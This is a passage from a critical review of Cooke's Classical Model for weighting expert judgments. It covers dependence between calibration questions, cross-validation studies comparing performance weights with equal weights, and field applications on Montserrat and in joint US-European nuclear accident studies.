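The simplest correction divides the expert's statistic by δ before comparing it with the chi-squared distribution:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N · I(s; p) / δ)

The software option that scores experts as if they had answered fewer questions uses the same calculation. Analysts had no statistical basis for choosing its setting until Calleo showed that it should be 1/δ.

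For experts A and B from the previous section, suppose the design effect is 2, so that their ten questions are worth only five. A's statistic falls from 0.89 to 0.44 and B's from 15.0 to 7.5. A's calibration score rises from 0.83 to 0.93, and B's from 0.0018 to about 0.057. B's information score is still twice A's, so her weight rises from 0.4% to about 11%, and the combined probability of failure becomes

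0.89 × 2% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 4.0%

That is almost double the original 2.1%, although neither expert has changed an answer. A design effect of 3 would raise the estimate to 6.7%, enough to trigger action by a decision-maker whose threshold is 5%. These are large design effects for ten questions. The largest average in Calleo's ten-question simulations was 1.62, which would give an estimate of about 3%.

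The simulations measure how often dependence between questions gives well-calibrated experts low scores. Calleo placed questions at random points on a square and made the correlation between them fall with distance. In the strongly dependent case, the correlation is close to 0.8 for neighbouring questions and about 0.3 for questions separated by three tenths of the square's side. The table gives the share of perfectly calibrated experts who scored below 0.05, which should be about 5%.

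| Questions | Share below 0.05, independent questions | Share below 0.05, strongly dependent questions | Effective number, strongly dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 6 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 24.8% | 9 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 10 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 13 |

The 68% figure is for 100 questions, far more than real panels use. With 10 to 20 questions, strong dependence causes between a seventh and a quarter of good experts to fail, which is still several times the intended rate.

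Adding more questions of the same kind makes the false rejections worse, because the apparent evidence grows faster than the real evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ after allowing for what the expert knows, the effective number of questions cannot exceed 3.684/ρ, however many the analyst asks. At ρ = 0.25, the limit is about 15.

Correcting the score for dependence between questions also makes it harder to detect overconfident experts. With 30 independent questions, the test gives a score below 0.05 to 65% of experts whose ranges are 65% as wide as they should be. With moderately dependent questions and a correction based on the true correlations, the share falls to 34%. Dependent questions contain less information about who is overconfident, and the corrected score reflects this.

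In practice, the analyst has to estimate the correlations from the same few answers. If all the true answers are higher than the experts expected, the experts may have been biased, or something unforeseen may have raised all the answers together. The analyst cannot fully distinguish these explanations from one set of answers. Calleo's estimated corrections removed 58% to 94% of the excess rejections when dependence was strong. They worked less well when a common factor made all the answers more extreme, in either direction, because this looks just like overconfidence.

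### How much dependence changes real panels

Calleo then re-analysed 45 published studies with 453 experts, who had each answered 7 to 21 calibration questions (median 10). On the standard score, 75.1% of the experts fell below the usual threshold of 0.05. The share dropped to 61.1% with an assumed design effect of 1.5, and to 52.5% with a design effect of 2. Dependence of this size could therefore explain a good part of the experts' poor record, but not all of it.

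The weights changed less than the scores, because the best-calibrated expert usually remained the best. A design effect of 1.25 still moved more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies. With a design effect of 2, this happened in 44% of the studies, and a different expert received the most weight in 9%.

These design effects were assumed, because most of the studies don't report enough about their questions to estimate the effects. For three panels that do (on political violence; terrorism and conflict; and oil and economic growth), Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The estimates depend a good deal on how the analyst describes the links between questions. For the oil panel's 20 questions, reasonable alternative descriptions gave the equivalent of about 8 to 14 independent questions.

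The oil panel also shows how much can depend on one person. Under the standard score, one expert with a calibration score of 0.011 received all the weight, because the other five scored below 0.001. The main correction raised that expert's score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight. Under one of the alternative descriptions, the second expert lost that weight again. On the political violence panel, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 and one got 98% of the weight. The correction reduced that to 85%, but the panel as a whole still looked badly calibrated.

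### Better scores, but not better forecasts

A more accurate calibration score may not lead to a better combined forecast, so Calleo also tested the weights on new questions. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 calibration questions. In one design, half the experts were biased or overconfident. In the other, six were well calibrated and two had mild faults. The well-calibrated experts included generalists, who gave the same broad distribution every time, and informed experts, who had noisy information about each answer.

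Calleo scored the combined distributions on 40 new questions with a proper scoring rule for quantiles and divided the result by the score for equal weights, so a ratio below 1 is an improvement. Performance weights without an optimised cut-off had ratios between 0.81 and 0.87, which means they reduced error by 13% to 19%. With an optimised cut-off, the reported ratios were between 0.94 and 1.01, so performance weights improved little on equal weights and sometimes did slightly worse.

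Calleo reports that the optimised weights were highly concentrated, equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.5 equally weighted experts. The standard weights without an optimised cut-off were equivalent to about three in the first design and about four in the second. This fits the algebra of averaging, in which reducing the influence of bad experts helps, but relying on a single good one loses the benefit of averaging several people's separate errors. Optimising also chooses among combinations by their results on the same 20 questions, which adds another way for luck to affect the outcome.

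Correcting for dependence did not improve the forecasts. Under strong dependence and without an optimised cut-off, the corrected weights scored 0.858 in the first design and 0.829 in the second, compared with 0.834 and 0.808 for the standard weights. The standard score was wrongly below 0.05 for about a quarter of the well-calibrated generalists, but losing them did little harm because informed experts remained. It also penalised the faulty experts more heavily, which helped. Calleo concludes that a valid measure of the evidence about an expert is not necessarily the best weight.

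These results depend on how Calleo built the panels. Several experts had real information about each answer, and the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, so skill carried over. A panel whose experts differed little in skill would gain much less from performance weights. The simulations therefore support performance weights where some experts clearly know more than others, but even there they give a reason to avoid the optimised cut-off.

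### When one expert carries the answer

Concentrated weights are risky partly because an expert who does well overall can still be wrong on a particular target question. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, asked eight experts about the flow of steel through the US economy and weighted them on nine calibration questions. The top expert got 30% of the weight. On one target question, this expert said, apparently by mistake, that less than half of the country's pig iron goes into a certain type of furnace, while the other seven said that most of it does. That 30% weight was enough to make the combined distribution fairly flat. If an optimised cut-off had given this expert all the weight, the panel would have reported the mistaken answer.

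Dong and colleagues suggest separate weights for separate areas of expertise, since someone may know a lot about recycling and little about primary steelmaking. But each area would need its own calibration questions, and splitting a short test into several shorter ones would make every weight noisier.

Performance weights also ignore how much the experts' errors overlap. In the general formula for two forecasts, the best weights depend on the covariance of the errors as well as their variances, but the Classical Model scores each expert separately. Hanea and Nane describe a defence panel on which three experts achieved 0.928, the highest calibration score possible with its 13 questions. Combining the three gave a worse result than using the best of them alone, and removing one particular expert restored the result. That expert's medians correlated at 0.55 with those of another of the three.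 Hanea and Nane suspect that such correlations cause the problem, but with 13 questions they could not establish how.

Some analysts already avoid the optimised cut-off. Cooke mentions that Willy Aspinall, who has run many of the method's panels, prefers a threshold low enough that every expert keeps some weight. Cooke considers this not really consistent with the theory of scoring rules but says it has worked well in practice.

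## Re-analysis of completed panels: performance weights against equal weights

Calleo's simulations assumed that experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on new ones. Researchers can check this with real experts by using completed panels, because the analysts kept every expert's quantiles and the true answers to the calibration questions. With these records, researchers can recombine the experts' answers under different weights and compare the results. They have mostly used the TU Delft database, the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens made available with their 2008 review, and the later panels that Cooke has posted online.

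### Scores on the questions that set the weights

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights, equal weights and the best single expert by their combined score, which is the calibration score times the information score. Performance weights scored highest on 27 of the 45 panels. On another 15, one expert received all the weight, so performance weights and the best expert gave the same result. The best expert scored highest on two panels and equal weights on one.

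Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on 44 of the 45 panels. In the scores that Cooke and Goossens list, the median ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score is about 2.9. A few ratios are in the hundreds, on panels where equal weights were very badly calibrated. More often, equal weights were slightly less well calibrated and much less informative.

This comparison is heavily biased towards performance weights, because the analysts chose the cut-off to maximise the same score on the same questions. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up. They add that if differences between experts didn't persist beyond the calibration questions, this would "cast a long shadow over performance-based combination".

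### Clemen's test and the argument about leaving one out

Clemen tested performance weights out of sample by removing one calibration question from a panel, recalculating the weights from the rest, using them to predict the missing answer, and repeating this for every question. Cooke, who checked and confirmed half of the results, reports that performance weights scored higher than equal weights on 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still score higher on at least 9 of the 14 panels 21% of the time, so Clemen's test gave little reason to prefer performance weights.

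Lin and Cheng, at Yuan Ze University in Taiwan, applied the same technique to more of the database. Their 2009 paper, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, covered 40 panels and, according to Cooke, found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights. Their study of 28 panels a year earlier had favoured performance weights.

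Cooke argues that leave-one-out testing is biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly and lowers the weight of those who answered it well, and the analyst then tests the new weights on that very question. Cooke illustrates this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After five heads and five tails, the evidence for each is equal, so each gets half the weight and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert's weight rises to four fifths and the combined probability of heads becomes

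0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

When the analyst removes a tail, the combined forecast gives that tail only a 32% chance. A removed head also gets a 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, the leave-one-out forecasts have a likelihood of 0.32¹⁰ instead of 0.5¹⁰, which is about a hundred times lower.

The example depends on an exact tie. Over many sets of independent tosses, leave-one-out testing gives a fair estimate of how well weights from nine tosses predict a tenth, if the analyst scores each prediction separately and adds the scores. But the calibration score depends on all the predictions together, so Cooke's objection has some force against leave-one-out tests of the Classical Model. The weights can also change a lot depending on which question is removed. On a panel about how radioactive material disperses in the air, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% as Cooke removed each of the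 23 questions in turn.

In 2008 Cooke instead split each panel's questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Thirteen panels had enough questions for this. Performance weights scored higher in 20 of the 26 comparisons, and Cooke calculated that this would happen only 0.12% of the time if the two methods were equally good. That figure treats the two halves of a panel as independent, although the same experts answered both. Counting by panel, performance weights scored higher on both halves of nine panels and equal weights on both halves of two, while each method scored higher on one half of the other two. If the methods were equally good, performance weights would lead in at least nine of the eleven panels with a consistent winner about 3% of the time.

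The median ratio in Cooke's 26 comparisons is about 1.8, compared with 2.9 for the full database on its own calibration questions. In one of the severe failures, on half of a panel about radioactive material washed out by rain, performance weights had a calibration score of 0.0001 and a combined score less than 1/300 of that of equal weights.

### Testing every possible split

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) wrote a program that tries every division of a panel's questions into a training set for calculating the experts' weights and a test set for checking them. With ten questions, there are 1,022 divisions with at least one question in each set.

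For training sets of eight questions, the calculation goes as follows. There are 45 ways to choose eight questions from ten. For each one, the program

1. scores the experts on the eight training questions and computes their weights, including the optimised cut-off;
2. combines the experts' distributions for the two remaining questions, once with these weights and once with equal weights;
3. scores both combined distributions on the two true answers.

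The program then averages each method's combined scores over the 45 test sets and divides the average for performance weights by the average for equal weights. A ratio above 1 means performance weights did better. To summarise several panels, researchers take the geometric mean of their ratios, so ratios of 4 and ¼ on two panels average to 1.

Eggstaff and colleagues applied this method to 62 panels. Averaged over all training set sizes, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on 45 panels (73%). Cooke's 2013 chapter gives the mean ratio of their scores as 2.46. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give 2.25 for the same data and warn that Eggstaff's team split the largest panels into several smaller ones with the same experts and counted each as a separate study.

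Colson and Cooke ran a corrected version of the program on 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. On the questions that set the weights, performance weights scored higher on all but one panel, with a mean ratio of 3.36. On test questions, the advantage was much smaller and depended on the share of questions used for training:

| Share of questions used for training | Panels (of 33) on which performance weights scored higher | Mean ratio of combined scores |
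|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 20 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 26 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |

Colson and Cooke base their main conclusion on the 80% row. If the methods were equally good, performance weights would score higher on 26 or more panels about one time in a thousand. Averaging over all training set sizes gives 23 panels and a probability of 1.8%. With training sets of 20% to 40%, the counts of 19 or 20 could easily be due to chance.

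They give sensible reasons for preferring 80%. Weights based on only a few questions vary a lot, and large training sets produce weights closer to those an analyst would use in a real panel, which are based on all the questions. But four years earlier Cooke had recommended training on fewer than half the questions and keeping at least eight for the test, partly because very small test sets suffer from the same bias as leave-one-out testing. Both recommendations are defensible, and performance weights do better than equal weights under either, but the strength of the evidence depends on which one the analyst follows.

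The studies also disagree about how many questions are best. In Eggstaff's data, performance weights were most likely to outscore equal weights when the test set had five more questions than the training set, and their lead shrank when training sets became very large. Colson and Cooke found that the lead grew with the size of the training set, but they note that few panels had enough questions to give reliable results for the largest training sets. Among their 33 panels, the total number of calibration questions did not correlate with the size of the lead, but most panels had about ten.

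The quality of the best expert mattered more. The ratio averaged 1.54 on panels where at least one expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and 1.14 on panels where nobody did. This fits the theory that performance weighting depends on having at least one good expert. But a panel's scores on its own calibration questions can be misleading. On a panel about surgical procedures, performance weights had a combined score of 0.61 on the questions used to set them, against 0.36 for equal weights, but out of sample their score was less than half that of equal weights. Colson and Cooke suggest using equal weights for any panel where performance weights fail the out-of-sample test.

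The latest update, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), covers 49 panels, including the 33 that Colson and Cooke had already analysed. It reports that performance weights scored higher than equal weights on 42 of the 49, with a mean ratio of 1.63. If the earlier results did not change, performance weights scored higher on all 16 new panels.

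### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

The out-of-sample advantage comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the test questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. With 80% training sets, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights scored about three quarters as high as equal weights on calibration and twice as high on information. Cooke and colleagues write that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range, and they conclude that the method gains information without sacrificing calibration.

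That conclusion is a little generous. An 80% split of a ten-question panel leaves two questions for testing, and on a test of that size a perfectly calibrated source averages about 0.56 under the Classical Model's formula. A source whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the true answers averages 0.48, and one whose ranges contain 70% averages 0.40. An average of 0.43 is therefore roughly what we would expect from 90% ranges that contain about three quarters of the true answers. Equal weights, at 0.54, are close to perfectly calibrated. These comparisons are rough because the test sets varied in size and medians can be off as well as ranges.

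Such small tests also penalize overconfidence less. A severely overconfident source, whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the answers, still gets an average calibration score of 0.33 on two questions. It would get a higher combined score than a perfectly calibrated source if its information score were 1.7 times as high. With five questions, Cooke's simulated averages are 0.50 for the calibrated source and 0.23 for the overconfident one, which would then need 2.2 times the information. A small test set therefore reduces the influence of calibration but not of information, which helps whichever method gives narrower ranges. This contradicts Colson and Cooke's argument that a small test set weakens the test equally for both methods and so leaves the ratio unaffected. The advantage to narrower ranges may explain part of the rise from 1.22 to 1.53 in the table.

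Whether to accept ranges half as wide that miss the truth somewhat more often depends on the decision. An engineer who needs a best estimate with a reasonable margin may accept them, but a regulator worried about the worst 5% of outcomes may not.

### Errors in the programs

Several teams wrote their own versions of the Classical Model, and their results didn't always match. Flandoli and colleagues (2011) randomly split each of five data sets 500 times, with at least eight questions in every test set. They found that performance weights were generally better calibrated than equal weights or their own new method.

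The supplement to the 2017 study reports that this program optimised the cut-off incorrectly and confused two of the scales for measuring information. Cooke could compare two of the panels with results from Eggstaff's program, which the researchers had checked against the standard software. On a panel about Vesuvius, Flandoli's team had reported a combined score of 0.377 for performance weights and 0.365 for equal weights. Eggstaff's program gave 0.231 for performance weights and 0.380 for equal weights. On the other panel, performance weights still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

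Cooke also found large discrepancies in Lin and Cheng's 2008 scores. For a panel on sulphur trioxide, they gave performance weights a combined score of 2.53, whereas Cooke and Goossens had published 0.55. For six of their 28 panels, Cooke could not identify which study in the database they had used. These discrepancies make Lin and Cheng's results hard to rely on, whichever weighting they favour. Eggstaff's program also contained some errors. The researchers corrected them before the 2017 study but did not recalculate the 2014 results.

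### Shuffling the experts

Splitting the questions leaves few for training and few for testing. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke therefore proposed in 2019 using all the questions at once to test whether the differences between experts are larger than chance would produce. This test evaluates the experts, not the combined distribution. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) explains the steps for a panel of 15 experts and ten questions.

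The computer creates an artificial expert by picking one real expert's answer at random for each question. It builds more artificial experts from the remaining answers until it has used them all, which gives a panel of 15, the same size as the real one. It then scores the artificial experts in the same way as the real ones, and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the real experts' scores differed only through luck, the real panel should look like a typical artificial one.

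The real panels' scores usually differed from those of the shuffled panels. The experts' average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled panels on 42 of the 49 panels. It was above the 95th percentile on 20 panels, where by chance we would expect two or three. The average is higher when a few people make most of the misses, because the others keep high scores, whereas shuffling spreads the misses across everyone. The best expert's calibration score also tended to be higher in the real panels, though the evidence for this was weaker.

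The shuffling test's result is good evidence that experts differ consistently across the questions in a session. But weights estimated from a few questions can still do worse than equal weights, so the result doesn't justify rejecting equal weights. Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, because equal weighting assumes there are no such differences. Only the split tests show whether ten questions are enough for performance weights to capture these differences.

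The result also varies between panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that rejecting the luck explanation for every panel would be wrong for about 22% of them. This estimate is rough because they got it by adding up p-values, which are not probabilities that the luck explanation is true.

### Predicting a single number

Some users want only a best estimate. The Classical Model doesn't reward experts for medians close to the truth, and Cooke's 2008 reply to Clemen mentions an earlier study that found no significant difference in accuracy between performance-weighted and equally weighted medians. Eggstaff and colleagues later found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. These predictions reuse the answers from only 62 panels, and panels with more questions contribute far more predictions.

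Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi measured how much closer the predictions were by comparing errors against a benchmark, the plain average of the experts' medians. For each question, they divided the benchmark's error by the error of another method, then took the geometric mean over all questions. They reported a mean ratio of 1.58 as a "58% improvement", although it means that the error was 37% lower than the benchmark's.

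| Prediction | Improvement over the plain average of medians, 2019 | Reduction in error, 2019 | Improvement, 2020 | Reduction in error, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 37% | 65% | 39% |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 43% | 30% | not given | not given |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 22% | 46% | 32% |

Dividing one of these ratios by another compares performance weights with equal weights on the same kind of forecast, which none of the figures does directly. In the 2020 results, the median of the performance-weighted distribution had an error about 12% smaller than the median of the equally weighted one, and in the 2019 results it was 18% smaller. Most of the headline improvement in 2020 therefore came from combining whole distributions instead of averaging medians, and combining distributions doesn't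 require calibration questions.

The comparison also appears to test the weights on the same questions used to set them, since neither paper describes splitting the questions for this part of the analysis, so the advantage on new questions is probably smaller than 12%.

### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

Averaging medians does badly because one extreme answer can pull the average far from the rest. Cooke and colleagues give an example from a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their equally weighted distribution was close to 200. An expert with a very high estimate adds only one forty-eighth of the total probability to the top end of that distribution, however high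 the estimate is.

Some analysts average the 5% and 95% quantiles too. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, this gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and overlaps neither. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argued in 2013 that averaging quantiles may be better because linear pools are often too wide, as Colson and Cooke explain in their 2018 review.

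On real panels, the narrower ranges produced by averaging quantiles were usually too narrow. In Colson and Cooke's 2017 study, averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 on 18 of the 33 panels, and below 0.001 on nine. The equally weighted pool fell below 0.05 on only one. Averaging quantiles did have the highest combined score on four panels, but an analyst without calibration questions could not identify them. The poor calibration of averaged quantiles is one of the more useful findings in the literature for analysts who decide against performance weights, because applying it takes no extra work.

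### How independent the evidence is

Cooke and his collaborators produced most of the favourable results. Mazzuchi worked on both Eggstaff's study and the later analyses with Cooke, and Aspinall was one of Flandoli's co-authors. The research centre where Colson worked ran 11 of the 33 panels in the 2017 study, and Aspinall ran about as many. These connections don't make the results wrong, and Cooke has published the data for others to check. But the researchers knew which result they hoped for when they made several choices about the analysis, such as the size of the training sets.

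Outside researchers have been less enthusiastic about performance weights, though their tests also have problems. Clemen's covered only 14 panels, and Lin and Cheng's had doubtful scores. According to Cooke and colleagues, Wilson and Farrow studied dependence between experts in the pre-2006 data and also found equal weights inferior, but questioned whether experts' performance persists. Calleo compared forecasts only in simulations.

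Some of the panels counted separately are also related. The 2020 paper treats the 49 panels as independent because they share no experts, but six of them concern the same kind of grant for enrolling children in health insurance, and the same centre ran all six. The successive studies also share data. Colson and Cooke removed the duplicates and the split panels from Eggstaff's data before combining it with their own, and performance weights scored higher on 54 of the remaining 73 panels. That is probably the best single count from the published tests, though it averages over all sizes of training set.

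Nearly all these comparisons measure performance with the Classical Model's own combined score. Lin and Huang used a conventional scoring rule in 2012, but Cooke rejects such rules for the reasons given earlier. The combined score can also be high when the forecasts are of little practical use. On one early panel, option traders predicted the next morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. Their calibration was excellent, and performance weights had more than twice the combined score of equal weights. But Cooke and Goossens report that the traders predicted the price no better than a historical average did.

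### From calibration questions to target questions

Every split test checks whether skill on some calibration questions carries over to other calibration questions. Analysts choose these questions as one set, often from the same reports, and experts answer them in the same session. Target questions may be harder, further in the future or about something that has never happened, so skill could carry over to them less well.

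The office-rent panel is a rare case in which the true answers to the target questions became available. The experts estimated the rents of properties that an investment firm managed, and the analysts obtained the actual rents a year later. Cooke's half-split test includes this panel, and the published scores indicate that one half was the 16 calibration questions about rent indices and the other was the 15 actual rents. On the actual rents, performance weights based on the index questions scored 0.35 for calibration and 0.67 for information, while equal weights scored 0.18 and 0.17. The combined score for performance weights was almost eight times that for equal weights.

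The result is striking, but it comes from one panel of five experts. The target questions also closely resembled the calibration questions, since both concerned Dutch office rents over a short period.

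## Field use in volcanology, nuclear safety and epidemiology

Few panels learn the true answers to their target questions, though the office-rent panel did. People usually call an elicitation a success because an authority used its estimates or because the combined distribution scored well on the calibration questions. Neither shows that the target estimates were right, and elicitations in volcanology, nuclear safety and epidemiology have often succeeded in one sense but not another.

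### How a session runs

Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed took one to three person-months. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, gives a wider range, from one person-month to one person-year. Each expert spends between a few hours and a week on the questions. Cooke and Goossens say that leaving out the calibration questions would reduce the effort only somewhat.

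The analyst first works out which uncertainties matter to the decision and writes target questions about them. Each question must state its background assumptions, because experts who imagine different conditions will disagree for reasons unrelated to what they know. The analyst then looks for calibration questions in the same field. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as what the population of Venice is. Experts do no better on these than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. Unpublished data and reports that are about to appear are better sources of calibration questions.

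One expert does a dry run of the questions. The whole panel then meets to discuss the issues, practise on about five calibration questions and see how the scoring works. The analyst then interviews each expert alone, for half a day at most, since Cooke and Goossens find that fatigue sets in after two hours. Experts often protest that they don't know the answer. The analyst replies that nobody does, and that someone who is very unsure should give a very wide range. If an expert asks whether an answer looks all right, the analyst declines to say.

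The analyst then scores the experts, combines their distributions and recalculates the result, leaving out one expert or one calibration question at a time. The experts get feedback, and the final report records their names, their reasoning and all the numbers. Published versions don't reveal which expert gave which answers, but readers can check the scores.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of damage from invasive species that ships carried into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about 2006 figures that US agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed and spending on sport fishing. They also answered 41 target questions about the same quantities in 2025, and about what those quantities would have been if the seaway linking the lakes to the Atlantic had never opened.

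The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. The equally weighted combination of their judgments scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted combination, which used only two of the nine experts, scored 0.928. The two methods gave similar medians, but the 90% ranges from equal weighting were 34% wider on average. The performance-weighted estimate of the total loss was $138 million a year. Nobody can observe the Great Lakes without the seaway, so the estimate's only possible empirical support is the good calibration score.

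### Volcanic forecasts on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, began erupting in July 1995 after 400 years of quiet. Its main danger is the pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash that kills almost everyone in its path. Volcanologists remembered an embarrassment on Guadeloupe in 1976, when the authorities evacuated a large population for several months because of an eruption that never developed, while scientists argued with each other in public. Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed using the Classical Model in such crises, and Montserrat was the first volcanic emergency where it was used.

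More than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the island's observatory over the next decade, and nearly all took part in elicitations. Aspinall considers this one of the method's main benefits, because a more hierarchical team would probably have ignored the local technicians and junior scientists. Answering semi-confidentially also made it easier for people to say what they believed when lives were at stake.

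The calibration questions were less impressive. Aspinall says the team wrote a few in a hurry during the first weeks of the crisis, to test judgement about hazards rather than scientific knowledge. Experts had to estimate, for example, the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows and the published cost of a well-known evacuation.

Cooke and Goossens list a Montserrat data set in which 77 people answered only five calibration questions. The optimised cut-off gives all the weight to one person, whose calibration score was 0.61. An expert gets that score by missing one of the five answers, provided the other four are split evenly above and below the expert's medians. With so few questions, an overconfident expert can easily get the highest score by luck, so relying on one person chosen this way would have been reckless.

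Aspinall instead calculated weights without the optimisation. Even then, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Scoring people as if they had answered half as many questions reduced the ratio to 174, and scoring them as if they had answered a third as many reduced it to 27. Aspinall says sponsors often find the more even weights easier to accept. These weights also widen the combined distribution, because more people's extreme answers count, and Aspinall defends this as a conservative picture of the scientists' uncertainty.

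The target questions changed as the volcano did, but most concerned one-off events. According to Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, the panel typically considered 10 to 30 scenarios at a meeting, such as a large explosion or a collapse of the lava dome within the next 12 months. It gave a probability and a range for each. In one case, the panel's median probability was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%, that the next significant development within a year would be a return of flowing lava.

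Analysts used these probabilities, census data and models of how far the flows would travel to run a computer simulation of many possible futures. Its main results were the chance that at least a given number of people would die and the yearly risk of death for someone living in each zone.

### Checking the Montserrat forecasts

The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) describes an elicitation of 15 scientists that March and calls the method experimental. Their mean estimate of how long the eruption would last was 2.4 years, with an upper end of about 50, and the observatory warned readers not to take the mean literally. The volcano went through five main episodes of dome growth, the last of which ended in February 2010. The range was wide enough to include this outcome, but the mean estimate was much too short.

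Other forecasts did better. When part of the crater wall began to deform in late 1996, the scientists judged slow crumbling the most likely outcome over the next three months, which is what happened. Early assessments had put the chance of a significant explosive eruption at 10%, and one occurred in September 1996. One eruption doesn't show that the 10% estimate was wrong, but the observatory admitted that nobody had recognised the build-up at the time.

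The most systematic check covers 110 scenario probabilities. It uses the Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average squared error / baseline's average squared error)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below zero. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, reports positive scores for 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%). Of the 75 forecasts about life-threatening events, 61 had positive scores. Aspinall gives this as 83%, as do Aspinall and Wadge, but 61 out of 75 is 81%. Of the other 35 forecasts, 23 had positive scores (66%).

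This is better evidence than most panels can offer, because it concerns the target questions themselves. Its strength depends on the baseline, which Aspinall and Wadge describe only as "uninformed". If the baseline was a 50% chance, a panel that gave a 20% chance to an event that didn't happen would score 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84. Most specific disasters don't happen in most years, so a panel could earn many positive scores just by calling each one unlikely. The forecasts also concern a single volcano, and many of them must have depended on the same underground conditions.

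The scores also don't show that performance weights helped, because neither Aspinall nor Aspinall and Wadge report a comparison with the forecasts that equal weights would have given. Montserrat is therefore good evidence that a structured panel can give useful advice in an emergency, but it does very little to show how to weight the panel's members.

The authorities accepted the process. A risk panel made the first comprehensive assessment in December 1997, six months after a pyroclastic flow had killed 19 people. A Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the UK government took over in 2003 and usually met every six months. The committee was still meeting in November 2022, when it predicted in its 27th assessment that activity would not increase over the coming year (Discover MNI, *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee*, 2022).

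The estimates' effect on the authorities' decisions is harder to determine. The observatory recommends changes to the hazard level from day to day, and officials gave the committee no formal account of why they moved the boundaries of the exclusion zone. Aspinall and Wadge say that few if any of these decisions can be linked directly to specific advice, although most were consistent with it. They also report that several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. When they wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. The committee, the observatory's monitoring and the evacuation of most of the island all contributed to that record, and nobody can separate their effects.

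### The joint US and European reactor studies

In nuclear safety, the sponsors of a joint US-European study paid for extensive calibration questions but then gave every expert the same weight. By 1990 the United States and the European Community had each developed a computer program for estimating the consequences of a nuclear accident, MACCS and COSYMA respectively. In 1991 their regulators began the joint study to assess how uncertain the programs' inputs were (Harper, *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*). The inputs included how fast radioactive particles settle on the ground and how much of the material in contaminated pasture ends up in animals.

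The project's page on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists six subject areas, from the spread of material through the air to late health effects. The first area had two panels of eight experts each. According to Cooke and Goossens, the joint studies invested more in training experts than any others they reviewed.

An earlier American study, known as NUREG-1150, had assessed the risk of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants and averaged its experts equally. Aspinall notes that the joint study kept much of that study's procedure while adding many elements of the Classical Model. The official results still used equal weights, to keep the balance between interests. The real change from NUREG-1150 was that calibration questions now allowed analysts to check the equally weighted distributions. Cooke and Goossens give the scores for both kinds of weights:

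| Subject | Experts | Calibration questions scored | Calibration, performance weights | Calibration, equal weights | Information, performance weights | Information, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Settling on dry surfaces | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Washing out by rain | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
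| Transfer to animals | 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| Transfer through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Doses inside the body | 8 | 28 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
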